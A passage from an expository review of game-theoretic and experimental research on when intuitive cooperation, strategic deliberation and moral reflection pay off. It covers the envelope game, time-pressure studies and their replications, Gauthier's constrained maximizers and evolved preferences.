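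Better intuition can lead agents to deliberate more. Among intuitive defectors, an agent gains from discovering that it is in a coordination game only if its partner has discovered it too. Attenders often cooperate in coordination games without deliberating, so an agent paired with one can gain from deliberating even if its partner hasn't.

Selection can also favour ignoring good information. If most encounters are coordination games, agents that always cooperate by habit may win even when they could intuitively tell these games from dilemmas. With b = 4 and c = 1, an agent that wrongly defects in a coordination game gives up 3, while one that wrongly cooperates in a dilemma loses only 1.

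This difference also favours less deliberation when deliberation is fallible. If p = 0.5 and deliberation identifies the game correctly 90% of the time, the dual-process cooperator's threshold in Bear and colleagues' formula falls from 0.5 to about 0.30. If accuracy is 75% or less, the agent does best never to deliberate. Fallible deliberators also cooperate more when their help brings a larger benefit. If b doubles to 8 while accuracy stays at 90%, the threshold falls to about 0.10, and agents cooperate in about 91% of dilemmas instead of 73%. Self-interested agents help strangers more in this case without caring about them, because they lose more by defecting mistakenly when the benefit is larger.

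### Neighbours and ways of learning

In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) placed 100 of these agents on networks where each played only with its neighbours. In each generation, one randomly chosen agent copied a neighbour's strategy, and it was more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. When agents had fewer neighbours, dual-process cooperators took over from intuitive defectors at lower values of p and deliberated less. The results were similar on rings, random networks and networks with a few highly connected agents.

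Mosleh and Rand attribute both effects to assortment. Copying neighbours produces clusters of similar agents, so an agent that defects after deliberating tends to meet partners that do the same. A calculation like the one behind Hamilton's rule shows how much this matters. If agents meet their own type in a fraction r of encounters and other partners at random, a type that deliberates slightly more often saves c in a dilemma but loses b in the fraction r where its partner has the same disposition. The best threshold becomes

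T = (1 − p)(c − rb).

At p = 0.5, an assortment of r = 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, and r = 1/4 lowers it to zero. Mosleh and Rand's simulations are consistent with this. Unconditional cooperation won at every value of p when agents had fewer than b/c (here, four) neighbours on average. Under those conditions, an agent that reflected on joint welfare would behave as selection favours, provided that it reflected once and didn't deliberate again to reach the same conclusion.

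The effect of networks depends on how agents learn. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2023) kept Mosleh and Rand's setting but had agents learn from their own results instead of copying neighbours. After each round, an agent became a little more likely to repeat whichever action had earned more, and raised or lowered its threshold depending on whether deliberation had been worthwhile. Intuitive defection still prevailed at low p and dual-process cooperation at high p, but having fewer neighbours now made cooperation harder to establish. With two neighbours each, agents switched from defection to cooperation only when p was above 0.5. They were also willing to give up about twice as much payoff to deliberate as Mosleh and Rand's agents were.

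Mastrandrea and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One likely reason is that agents who learn only from their own experience don't become copies of their neighbours, so small neighbourhoods no longer produce much assortment. Agents with few neighbours also have less experience to learn from, since they can compare two actions only if they tried both in the same round. (The printed payoffs for repeated games would make defection at least as good as cooperation there. This is probably a misprint, because the simulated agents did learn to cooperate in those games.)

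### Choosing not to find out

So far agents have avoided thinking only to save time and effort. Trimmer and colleagues explain in *Zoo of models of deliberate ignorance* that, in standard models of a single decision-maker, free information never does harm on average because the decision-maker can always ignore it. But when others can see that an agent has informed itself, they may treat it differently. Refusing information for this reason is called strategic ignorance.

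In the worked case with p = 0.5 and d = 1, suppose that everyone cooperates without deliberating, but defects against any partner they see deliberating. Someone who deliberates half the time then earns 1.375, rather than the 3.125 they would earn without this threat, while agents who never deliberate earn 3. The threat preserves full cooperation by deterring everyone from finding out when defection would benefit them. Jagau and van Veelen found that strategic ignorance makes full cooperation possible under a wider range of conditions.

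The threat works only if partners notice deliberation before they act. It would also penalize moral reflection, unless partners could tell what the agent was thinking about. Partners may also trust an agent more if it refuses to consider what it would lose by cooperating, which can be an advantage in itself. Agents can sometimes avoid the problem by waiting. Jagau and van Veelen describe equilibria in which players wait to see whether a game is repeated instead of deliberating to find out.

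### Time pressure and cooperation in people

If people are dual-process cooperators, they should cooperate more in one-off dilemmas when they have little time to think. In encounters where cooperation can benefit them, thinking should make little difference. The underlying idea, which Rand and his collaborators call the social heuristics hypothesis, is that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into habit, and that deliberation adjusts the habit to the specific situation.

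David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this in 2012 with a public goods game, a social dilemma for several players. Four strangers each received some money and decided how much to put into a common project. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided the result equally. Someone who withheld a cent therefore ended up half a cent richer and left the other three worse off by one and a half cents in total. Half of the participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Those under time pressure contributed more. (Researchers have since made similar comparisons between language models that reason before choosing and models that don't.)

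*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Encouraging intuition over deliberation raised cooperation by 17.3% in games where cooperating couldn't benefit the player, and had no significant effect in games where it could. Rand's *Social dilemma cooperation* analysed 31 studies with 13,447 participants and found that intuition increased cooperation by similar amounts in men and women. In dictator games, where one person decides how much money to give another, intuition increased giving only among women.

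Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, tried to replicate the effect directly in a series of online experiments and failed. In the experiment closest to the original procedure, people under time pressure contributed an average of 24.7 of 40 cents and people who had to wait contributed 22.3, but the difference was not significant. In two others, the hurried participants gave the same amount as those who waited or slightly less. When the experimenters asked one group to work out a payoff in the game, only 10% gave the right answer and another 33% were partly right. Some contributions may reflect confusion about the game rather than a habit of cooperating.

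In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published a 21-laboratory replication of one of the 2012 experiments. The result depended heavily on which participants they counted. The table gives the contributions of hurried participants minus those of delayed participants, in percentage points of the money available.

| | All participants | Only those who kept to the time limit |
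|---|---|---|
| **Original experiment** | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| **21 laboratories** | −0.4 | 10.4 |

About 66% of participants in the time-pressure group took longer than 10 seconds. Leaving them out makes the groups hard to compare, because people who decide quickly may be more generous for other reasons. Including them dilutes any real effect of time pressure, but dilution doesn't fully explain the result. If time pressure had raised contributions by 10.4 points among the third who complied, the difference between the full groups should have been about 3.5 points, not roughly zero.

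Later experimenters tried to get more people to decide in time. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) describes experiments in which participants practised fast decisions beforehand or lost money for each second they took. According to Mosleh and Rand, one preregistered experiment that solved the problem again found more cooperation under time pressure. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) also reported that improved tests supported the hypothesis. But studies with better compliance don't generally find larger effects.

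The result also depends on how experimenters encourage intuition. In the combined data, the positive effect is no longer statistically detectable without six experiments, about 7% of the data, in which experimenters told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason. Capraro points out that such instructions may lead participants to do what they think an emotional person would do. The dispute continues, as Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, presented 91 experiments on one-off cooperation as further evidence for his hypothesis. Any effect of time pressure alone is probably much smaller than the first experiments suggested.

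Stronger interference with thinking can have the opposite effect. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made choices more selfish, and suggests that cooperation may first rise and then fall as people think more. On this account, people need a moment's thought to recognize that an unfamiliar game resembles situations in which they normally cooperate, and with more thought they notice that this game won't be repeated.

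Studies of cognitive load, in which a second task occupies memory or attention during the decision, also conflict. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* cites evidence that load increases cooperation. But Laura Mieth, Axel Buchner and Raoul Bell found in 2021 that people who had to classify tones while playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less and punished defectors less than people without the extra task.

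These conflicts may arise partly because intuition and deliberation can produce the same responses. De Neys criticizes models in which only deliberation can produce certain responses. If a person has both a generous and a selfish intuition, hurrying that person could strengthen either one. Capraro's later meta-analysis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2023), links intuition with self-preservation, including an aversion to ending up with less than others.

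### What people think about when they have time

People told to wait ten seconds before deciding may spend the time thinking about their own payoff or about the other players. *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* distinguishes rational deliberation, which aims to maximize one's own profit, from empathic deliberation, which considers the other person's feelings. This is close to the distinction between strategic deliberation and moral reflection, although a person can reflect on a principle without feeling empathy for anyone.

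Daniel Batson and Nadia Ahmad tested the effect of empathy in 2001. Participants in a one-off prisoner's dilemma learned that the other player had already defected, so cooperating could only cost them money. Without a prompt to feel empathy, about 5% cooperated anyway. Among those who had read about the other player's troubles and imagined how she felt, about 45% did. Thinking about the other person made participants much more likely to choose the option that earned them less.

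Deliberation can also increase concern for the total payoff when people aren't told to feel empathy. In 2016, Valerio Capraro, Brice Corgnet and colleagues reported from experiments in the United States and India that deliberation favoured socially efficient choices by helping people disregard how their share compared with others'. In Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's first experiment, 43% of hurried participants playing with humans gave cooperative reasons for their choices, as did 57% of those who had to wait. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and participants gave their reasons only after choosing.

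## Why partners trust those who do not calculate

In Rand's public goods games, players didn't see how long the others took to decide, but outside the laboratory people often notice. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game in which thinking takes no effort but partners can see who does it. Agents in this game can think only about how much they would gain by defecting, so their deliberation is strategic.

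### The envelope game

Suppose a warehouse keeper stores a merchant's shipments, and each shipment comes with a sealed letter containing a rival's offer for the goods. Every round has four steps:

1. Chance sets the offer, which is low with probability p and high otherwise.
2. The keeper opens the letter or leaves it sealed.
3. She cooperates by guarding the goods or defects by selling them.
4. The merchant, who has watched both choices, stays or leaves. If he stays, another round follows with probability w.

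When the keeper cooperates, she earns a and the merchant earns b. When she sells, she earns L if the offer was low and H if it was high, and the merchant loses D. Hoffman and colleagues assume that H > L > a, so even a low offer pays more than the fee for one shipment. They also assume that low offers are more common than high ones, and that D is large enough that the merchant loses on average with a keeper who sells only when the offer is high, which means pb < (1 − p)D.

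Take a = b = 1, L = 2, H = 10, D = 5 and p = w = 0.8. If nobody ends the partnership it lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth 5 to each side. Each cell gives the keeper's expected total and then the merchant's:

| Keeper | Merchant leaves if she opens a letter or sells | Merchant leaves only if she sells | Merchant always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates without looking** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
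| **Looks and always cooperates** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Looks and sells only at the high price** | 2.8, −0.2 | 7.8, −0.6 | 2.8, −0.2 |
| **Always sells** | 3.6, −5 | 3.6, −5 | 3.6, −5 |

If the merchant leaves whenever she opens a letter, a keeper who has opened one might as well sell, which earns her 3.6 on average. She does better to leave the letters sealed and earn 5. In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

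pL + (1 − p)H ≤ a/(1 − w).

The left side is the average temptation and the right side is the value of the whole partnership. If the merchant objects only when the keeper sells, she does best to open every letter and sell when the offer is high. She would refuse every offer after seeing it only if H ≤ a/(1 − w), so the largest temptation now matters instead of the average. With these payoffs, cooperation requires at least a 72% chance of another round if she doesn't look and 90% if she does. Mutual distrust, in which she always sells and he always leaves, is an equilibrium whatever that chance is.

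Hoffman and colleagues show that even a small chance of meeting a keeper who opens her letter makes it worthwhile for a merchant to watch for opened letters. When every keeper leaves her letter sealed, a merchant who watches only for sales does just as well. But with a keeper who looks and sells only at the high price, he loses 0.2 by leaving when she opens the letter and 0.6 by waiting until she sells.

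Agents can reach these outcomes without working them out. Hoffman and colleagues ran the replicator equation on two populations, one for each role, from 10,000 random starting mixtures for each of 50 values of a. After 1,000 generations, the populations had settled into distrust, cooperation without looking, or a mixture of cooperators who looked and cooperators who didn't, whose partners cared only about defection. The cooperative outcomes were stable only where the equilibrium conditions held. Cooperation without looking also survived when some partners ignored looking. In the warehouse example, it survives as long as at least 56% of merchants leave a keeper who opens a letter. Over time, keepers might come to feel that opening the letter is wrong.

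### A single encounter

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, obtained a similar result without future rounds. The partner sees whether the actor looked, then decides whether to deal with her. If he refuses, both get zero. If he accepts, she chooses to cooperate or defect. In their simulations, cooperation gives each player 4. Defection gives the actor 1 and the partner −2 when the temptation is low, and 5 and −10 when it is high.

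Suppose the temptation is low 40% of the time. An actor who hasn't looked earns 4 by cooperating and 3.4 on average by defecting, so the partner can rely on her to cooperate. An actor who has looked would defect whenever it paid 5. She would average 4.6 and he would lose 4.4, so he refuses and she gets nothing. Working backwards from the last move, Hilbe and colleagues found that the actor cooperates without looking when

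(H − a)/(H − L) ≤ p < D/(b + D),

where D is the partner's loss when the temptation is high. With these payoffs p must lie between 0.25 and 0.71. Below that range the actor would defect even without looking, so partners refuse everyone. Above it, high temptations are so rare that partners accept an actor who looks.

Hilbe and colleagues then let 100 actors and 100 partners copy whoever earned more. At p = 0.1, partners mostly refused to deal. At p = 0.4, actors soon stopped looking and cooperated. At p = 0.8, they looked and cooperated 80% of the time, which was less than at p = 0.4 even though temptation was rarer. Not looking helps most when the actor's most tempting opportunities to defect also hurt the partner most. If the partner lost only 2 from a highly tempting defection and 10 from a less tempting one, the range of p in which not looking helps would shrink to between 0.25 and 0.33.

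### What people do when others can see them decide

Rand's social heuristics hypothesis explains uncalculating cooperation as a habit that saves effort, but saving effort alone wouldn't explain why people do it more when others can see how they decide. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports this effect in two experiments. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants considered the cost. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and those cooperators did turn out to be more trustworthy.

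Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the test of cost-checking in one of five experiments, which together had 13,073 participants. A participant with 10 pence learned that someone had entrusted all their money to another player and got nothing back. Helping the victim would cost between 0 and 10 pence, and the participant could check the exact amount (always 5 pence) before deciding. Then an observer with 10 pence chose how much to send to the participant. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the participant decided what share to return.

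The share of participants who checked the cost was 78% when observers couldn't see the decision process and 69% when they could. The table shows the average shares sent and returned.

| | Did not check the cost | Checked the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers sent to helpers** | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| **Helpers returned** | 48.7% | 43.5% |
| **Observers sent to non-helpers** | 28.8% | 29.8% |
| **Non-helpers returned** | 15.7% | 21.3% |

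The difference in what helpers returned is statistically significant. The difference in what observers sent them is not significant in the full sample, but it is among observers who understood the instructions best (68.3% versus 62.7%). Observers cared far more about whether someone helped than about whether they had checked.

By these averages, helpers who hadn't checked earned less. They received about 19.0 pence after tripling and kept 9.8, while helpers who had checked received 18.2 and kept 10.3. The uncalculating helpers were trusted slightly more, but they returned more than the extra trust brought in. To come out ahead, they would need partners who stayed longer or brought others, as the merchant's loyalty benefits the keeper in the envelope game. A single round of trust doesn't measure whether partners do either.

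The pattern was different when participants could pay to take money from the cheat instead of helping the victim. In private, 67% checked their own cost, compared with 54% when observed. Observers sent slightly more to punishers who had checked than to those who hadn't (51.5% versus 48.8%), but the difference was not significant. People avoided looking calculating even though observers didn't seem to hold it against them. Engeler and Raihani had expected uncalculated punishment to win trust too, but to be a weaker signal than uncalculated help, because someone who hesitates to punish may be worried about the harm it does.

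### Trust in people who follow rules

People also use a person's moral judgments to decide whether to trust them. In a sacrificial dilemma, killing one person would save several others. Deontological judgments reject the killing because it breaks a moral rule, and utilitarian or consequentialist judgments accept it because fewer people die. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported in 2016 that people prefer partners who make deontological judgments and trust them with more money. This evidence is more relevant to moral reflection than the envelope game is, since a consequentialist weighs harm to other people rather than her own gain. But a judgment doesn't show how someone reached it, and a person might reject the killing after long thought.

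This distrust may be reasonable, because a partner who would sacrifice one stranger to save five might also sacrifice her friend to save five strangers. *The costs of being consequentialist* distinguishes this willingness to use harm as a means from impartial beneficence, which gives a stranger's welfare as much weight as a friend's. It treats both as sources of distrust. Someone who weighs everyone's welfare equally might be an excellent citizen and still benefit her partners less than someone who puts them first.

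People who make deontological judgments don't always deserve the extra trust. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* describes a trust game with real money in which others expected them to be more trustworthy than people who made consequentialist judgments, but they weren't. *Correction* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2019) gives the average amounts sent to the two groups as 57.7% and 69.2%. In an earlier hypothetical public goods game run by other researchers, people who made deontological judgments did cooperate more, as others expected.

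A person who endorses rules can therefore receive more without returning more, and so benefit more than uncalculating helpers did. But anyone can condemn the killing in a hypothetical dilemma, and if enough opportunists do so, partners who keep track of what they get back should stop giving more to people who condemn it.

The preference for deontologists has other limits. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) point out that earlier researchers had used only a small set of dilemmas and hadn't tested whether details such as the severity of the harm mattered.

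### Looking at one's own gain and at harm to others

The keeper can learn from the sealed letter only what she could gain, not how badly the merchant needs his goods. Hoffman and colleagues draw a similar distinction for politicians, noting that voters want a leader to think carefully about how many people an invasion would kill, but not about how it would affect her chances of re-election. By this reasoning, partners should penalize people for deliberating strategically about their own interests, but welcome at least some moral reflection.

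They can do so only if they can tell which is which. The single encounter, with the temptation low 40% of the time, can also include a moral reflector, who looks to find out which action is best for both players together. Cooperation is always best for the pair, so she always cooperates and her partner earns 4. With an opportunist who looks, he loses 4.4 on average. If he can't tell the two apart, dealing with people who look is worthwhile for him only if at least 52% of them are moral reflectors. If the share is smaller, he refuses them all, and the reflector gets nothing instead of 4.

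Having more moral reflectors among the people who look doesn't protect the reflectors for long. When partners accept everyone who looks, opportunists earn 4.6 and moral reflectors earn 4, so opportunists spread until partners start refusing again. Moral reflectors are in a better position when high temptations are rarer. At p = 0.7, an opportunist lowers the partner's payoff by only 0.2 on average, so partners will accept people who look if one in twenty of them is a moral reflector.

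If cooperation never harmed a third party, a moral reflector could stop looking, as agents can in Bear and Rand's model. If she does have to look, her questions may help her partner judge her motives. When someone is asked to read a draft, "How many pages?" is about the reader's own effort, and "When do you need it back?" is about the writer's deadline. But some questions could come from either motive. A trader who asks why grain is so cheap might be worried about hungry people or about a lawsuit, and someone who sees only her hesitation has even less to go on.

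Engeler and Raihani tested this distinction. In two of their experiments, participants knew that helping or punishing would cost them 5 pence but could check how much it would help the victim or hurt the cheat. Observers sent 63.1% to helpers who hadn't checked the benefit and 61.5% to those who had. They sent 45.5% to punishers who hadn't checked the harm and 48.5% to those who had. Neither difference is significant. Engeler and Raihani had expected people to check the harm more often when observed, but among those who understood the instructions best, 75% checked in private and only 64% when observed.

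Checking the effect on others therefore brought no clear penalty or reward. But checking is an imperfect test of moral reflection, because a participant could also check in the hope that the benefit was too small to be worth 5 pence.

Some reflection about principles does attract disapproval. In research on taboo trade-offs, such as weighing a life against money, observers judged people more harshly for deliberating longer, even when they made the right choice. Hoffman and colleagues, who cite this research, argue that a reputation for never considering such trade-offs benefits the individuals who have it, but that the resulting rules, such as a ban on euthanasia, harm society.

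### When observers cannot verify reasons

Moral reflection can also lead someone to make an exception, and partners may not be able to check whether it was justified. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*. People first decide whether to contribute to a public good, and then meet strangers who decide whether to trust them. In their worked example, someone who contributes normally loses 0.5 and gives others 0.75. One time in five, the contributor is ill or overworked and would lose 2, so contributing would do more harm than good. Observers can't always tell this hardship from an excuse.

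Under a flexible norm, observers also trust people who seem to have a good reason for not contributing. Under a rigid norm, they trust only contributors. An observer gives up 1 to trust someone and gets back 2 if that person repays, so the flexible norm works only if at least half of the people with accepted excuses repay. Suppose 60% of the population repays trust and 30% shirks whenever it can. If one in ten shirkers is accepted as a hardship case, 54% of the people with accepted excuses will repay. If three in ten are, the figure falls to 44% and the flexible norm collapses.

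A rigid norm can sometimes sustain cooperation where a flexible one can't, but it treats justified exceptions as defections. Someone who doesn't contribute because they correctly conclude that it would do more harm than good loses as much trust as a shirker. The agents in this model think strategically about their reputations and differ only in patience, so none of them reflects morally. But observers who judged only by contributions would still treat someone who held back for moral reasons as a shirker.

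Lie-Panis and colleagues expect flexible norms among friends and relatives and rigid ones among strangers. If they are right, the grain trader can explain her refusal to shippers who have known her for years, while new customers may conclude that she is unreliable. No new data support the model, and it doesn't show how either norm would spread.

### Faked spontaneity

Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to. They point out that others can detect deliberation, because people who deliberate take longer, their pupils widen, and their hearts beat faster. Hilbe and colleagues consider this assumption weaker than the one Robert Frank needs for his theory that emotions commit people to cooperate, because Frank has to assume that nobody displays the emotion and defects anyway.

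Partners don't have to catch an agent every time she looks. Suppose the keeper secretly opens each letter and sells at the high price. She would earn 7.8 instead of 5 if the merchant never noticed. But if he leaves once he notices an opened letter, her advantage disappears when his chance of noticing each one reaches about 31%. The agent only has to be partly readable, a condition Gauthier calls translucency.

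People do exploit signals they can fake. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had participants choose between a generous and a mean split of some money, and then play a trust game. Some knew in advance that their choice might affect how much others trusted them. Some could later reveal only their true choice, while others could lie about it. A generous choice won the most trust when the person had made it without knowing about the trust game and couldn't lie about it. Mean participants lied when they could, and then betrayed the people who trusted them.

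Someone who calculated last week what they would give up by doing a favour can agree to it today without hesitating, so agreeing quickly is weaker evidence of motives in familiar situations than in unexpected ones.

Partners may also care less than the envelope game implies about whether someone looks at what they could gain by cheating. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports that people deciding whether to trust someone often didn't find out how much that person could gain by cheating. When they did know, they underestimated how much it mattered. People who don't consider what a partner could gain by cheating have little reason to mind if the partner considers it.

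## When moral dispositions and preferences pay their way

In the envelope game, the keeper decides with each new letter whether to open it. She could instead settle the question permanently by becoming someone who doesn't open letters. Philosophers have asked whether a purely self-interested person would choose such a character if she could. Economists have asked which preferences would spread if nobody chose them and the more successful ones became more common. None of the agents in these models reflects morally, although some behave as if they had. The philosophers' agent deliberates strategically, choosing a character for its benefits, and the economists' agents deliberate only about how to get what they already want.

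### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes imagines a Foole who sees why he should make agreements but not why he should keep them when breaking them would benefit him more. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that the Foole is wrong even about his own interests.

Gauthier compares a straightforward maximizer, who always does what benefits him most, with a constrained maximizer, who gives up some of what she could get to keep to a fair arrangement that benefits everyone in it. (An arrangement is fair, roughly, if the largest proportional concession that anyone makes is as small as possible.) She does this only with people she expects to do the same, and looks after herself with anyone else. She would keep her word even if nobody could ever find out that she had broken it, so she isn't just protecting her reputation.

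Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two arguments that Gauthier sets against each other for the case where everyone can see everyone else's disposition. The argument for straightforward maximization assumes that the partner's behaviour is fixed. If he is going to cooperate, an agent gains more by cheating him, and if he isn't, the two dispositions do equally well. Gauthier rejects this argument because a partner who can see the agent's disposition will cooperate only with a constrained maximizer, so a straightforward maximizer never gets the chance to cheat him.

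Real people can't read each other this well. Gauthier assumes that they are translucent, which means that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. To illustrate, he supposes that an encounter is worth 1 to someone who cheats a cooperator, 2/3 to each of two people who cooperate, 1/3 to each if neither does, and 0 to the victim of a cheat. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets cheated. When recognition fails in any other way, both people get 1/3. The average payoffs are then

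- constrained maximizer: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximizer does better when

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If constrained maximizers make up half the population, they must be more than three times as likely to recognize one another as to fall for a cheat. If they make up a tenth, they must be more than eleven times as likely. With p = 2/3 and q = 1/5, the payoffs are:

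| Share of constrained maximizers | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **50%** | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| **90%** | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The two dispositions do equally well when about 43% of the population are constrained maximizers. Constrained maximizers spread above that share and die out below it, as tit-for-tat players do around their own threshold. Gauthier's argument therefore gives a self-interested person reason to be a constrained maximizer only where enough other people already are.

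His payoffs also make the test harder than it needs to be, because they are equivalent to a donation game in which the benefit is only twice the cost. For any benefit b and cost c, the condition is

p/q > 1 + c/[r(b − c)].

With b = 4 and c = 1, the required ratio falls to about 1.7 when constrained maximizers make up half the population and to 4.3 when they make up a tenth. At the table's recognition levels, they would need to make up only a seventh of the population to start spreading.

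Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds a case that Gauthier left out. One constrained maximizer may recognize the other but be mistaken for a cheat, so that she cooperates and her partner doesn't. With Gauthier's payoffs, this mistake doesn't hurt constrained maximizers as a group. The partner gets 1 and she gets 0, an average of 1/2, while they would have averaged 1/3 if neither had cooperated. Such mistakes would hurt the group in a game where the victim lost more than her partner gained.

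### Mimics and second thoughts

Straightforward maximizers gain by passing for constrained ones, and q rises as these cheats get better at it. In an evenly divided population with p = 2/3, constrained maximizers lose their advantage once cheats fool them more than 22% of the time. Gauthier replies that constrained maximizers also gain from learning to spot cheats, and that constraint benefits only people who have developed this skill. The outcome then depends on which group learns faster. A very good mimic, such as David Hume's sensible knave, cheats only when it is quite safe, so most of his partners are as well off with him as with an honest person.

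People seem able to read one another to some extent. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) collects the evidence. In one experiment, strangers predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma much better if they had first talked for thirty minutes, or even ten. In another, observers could predict a player's choice from a photograph of the player's face at the moment of decision. In a third, people who watched videos of strangers telling Little Red Riding Hood could distinguish the altruists from the rest. But Gauthier's argument needs more than a modest ability to tell people apart, because when constrained maximizers are rare, almost everybody they meet is a potential cheat, and a small rate of mistakes is enough to ruin them.

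Other critics accept that the disposition benefits the agent but deny that this makes it rational to act on it. A constrained maximizer would do better to defect once her partner has cooperated, whatever she gained earlier from being trustworthy. Gauthier answers that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to make the choices that express it. Derek Parfit offered a counterexample in which a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

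This dispute doesn't affect selection, since an advantageous disposition will spread whether or not philosophers would call the resulting acts rational. It does matter for an agent who reconsiders each time. If she concludes that keeping her word is irrational once her partner has cooperated, she will break it, and others will expect this of translucent people who are likely to reason this way. More deliberation could then drive away the partners who made the disposition worth having.

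Franssen objects to an earlier step in the argument, the choice of a disposition. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one rational person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If everybody is choosing, the best choice for each depends on what the others choose. In the worked example, someone who expects more than 43% of people to become constrained maximizers should become one too, and someone who expects fewer shouldn't. Rationality alone doesn't tell them which to expect. (Peter Danielson later tested ideas like Gauthier's by writing the players as computer programs.)

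### Frank's honest people

Gauthier's agents choose to be constrained. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) argues that feelings can bind people without such a choice. A blush can embarrass people by giving away a lie, but those known to blush easily can benefit when they need others to trust them.

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains the problem with a dilemma from Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper would now free his victim if he could be sure that she wouldn't go to the police. She promises not to, but he can't trust her promise, because once she is free she loses nothing by breaking it. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could turn the other in. Most people have no such crime to confess to, but Frank argues that emotions can often make promises credible instead. Two friends who open a restaurant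 together may each be able to steal from the other without getting caught, but the business is safe if each would feel too guilty to steal and can tell that the other would too.

If guilt is so useful, why do some people still lack it? Frank's answer is that checking somebody's character takes effort, and people make that effort only when there are enough cheats about. In the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, suppose that an honest person can give up 0.5 to check potential partners, and that those who check deal only with other honest people. An honest person who checks earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. One who doesn't check earns 4x − 1, where x is the share of honest people in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile as long as x is below 87.5%.

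When less than 87.5% of the population is honest, honest people check and earn 2.5, while cheats can deal only with other cheats and earn nothing, so honesty spreads. Above 87.5%, nobody checks. A cheat then earns 4x, where x is the honest share, which is 1 more than an honest person earns, so cheating spreads. The population therefore moves towards 87.5% honest from either side and stays mixed. If checking takes less effort, fewer cheats survive, but some do unless checking takes no effort at all.

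The mixture arises because honest people adjust their vigilance to the number of cheats, whereas Gauthier's p and q are fixed. Frank also lets honest people seek each other out before they deal. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, point out that Frank's agents interact only once after pairing up, and that he takes as given the information that brings honest people together. The model therefore doesn't show how reliable signs of honesty came to exist. The agents also don't have to think about right and wrong, since a person who blushes or feels guilty by instinct is as good a partner as one whose guilt follows from her principles.

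### Letting preferences evolve

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari gave economists a general method for such questions in 1992, the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its preferences, given what others do. The resulting behaviour determines each agent's fitness, and fitness determines which preferences become more common. What an agent wants can differ from what increases its fitness. Economists usually assume that behaviour settles much faster than preferences change, so they first work out how the agents will play and then compare the fitness of agents with different preferences.

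Suppose that in a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, some people feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 2 whenever they defect on someone who cooperates. The guilt changes what they want to do but doesn't directly affect their fitness. If everybody can see who is prone to guilt, two guilt-prone people can rely on each other, because each would get only 4 − 2 = 2 in satisfaction from defecting and gets 3 from cooperating. When a guilt-prone person meets a selfish one, both defect and earn nothing. If pairs form at random and the share of guilt-prone people is x, guilt-prone people earn 3x on average and selfish people earn 0, so guilt spreads from any starting share.

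Now suppose nobody can see who is prone to guilt. A guilt-prone person cooperates only if she expects more than half of her partners to cooperate. While she cooperates, she earns 1 less than a selfish person in every encounter, as an unconditional cooperator would. Guilt-prone people therefore become rarer until they make up half the population, when they start defecting. From then on they earn as much as selfish people and can persist indefinitely, but their guilt no longer affects what they do. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt showed in 1998 that conditional cooperators can't survive when preferences are invisible, because they can't adapt their behaviour to each partner.

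Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) extended the comparison to many games and to every possible preference, assuming that pairs form at random. As Wang and Wu summarize the results, only efficient outcomes survive when everyone can see everyone's preferences, and self-interested behaviour survives when nobody can see them. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied cases close to each extreme.

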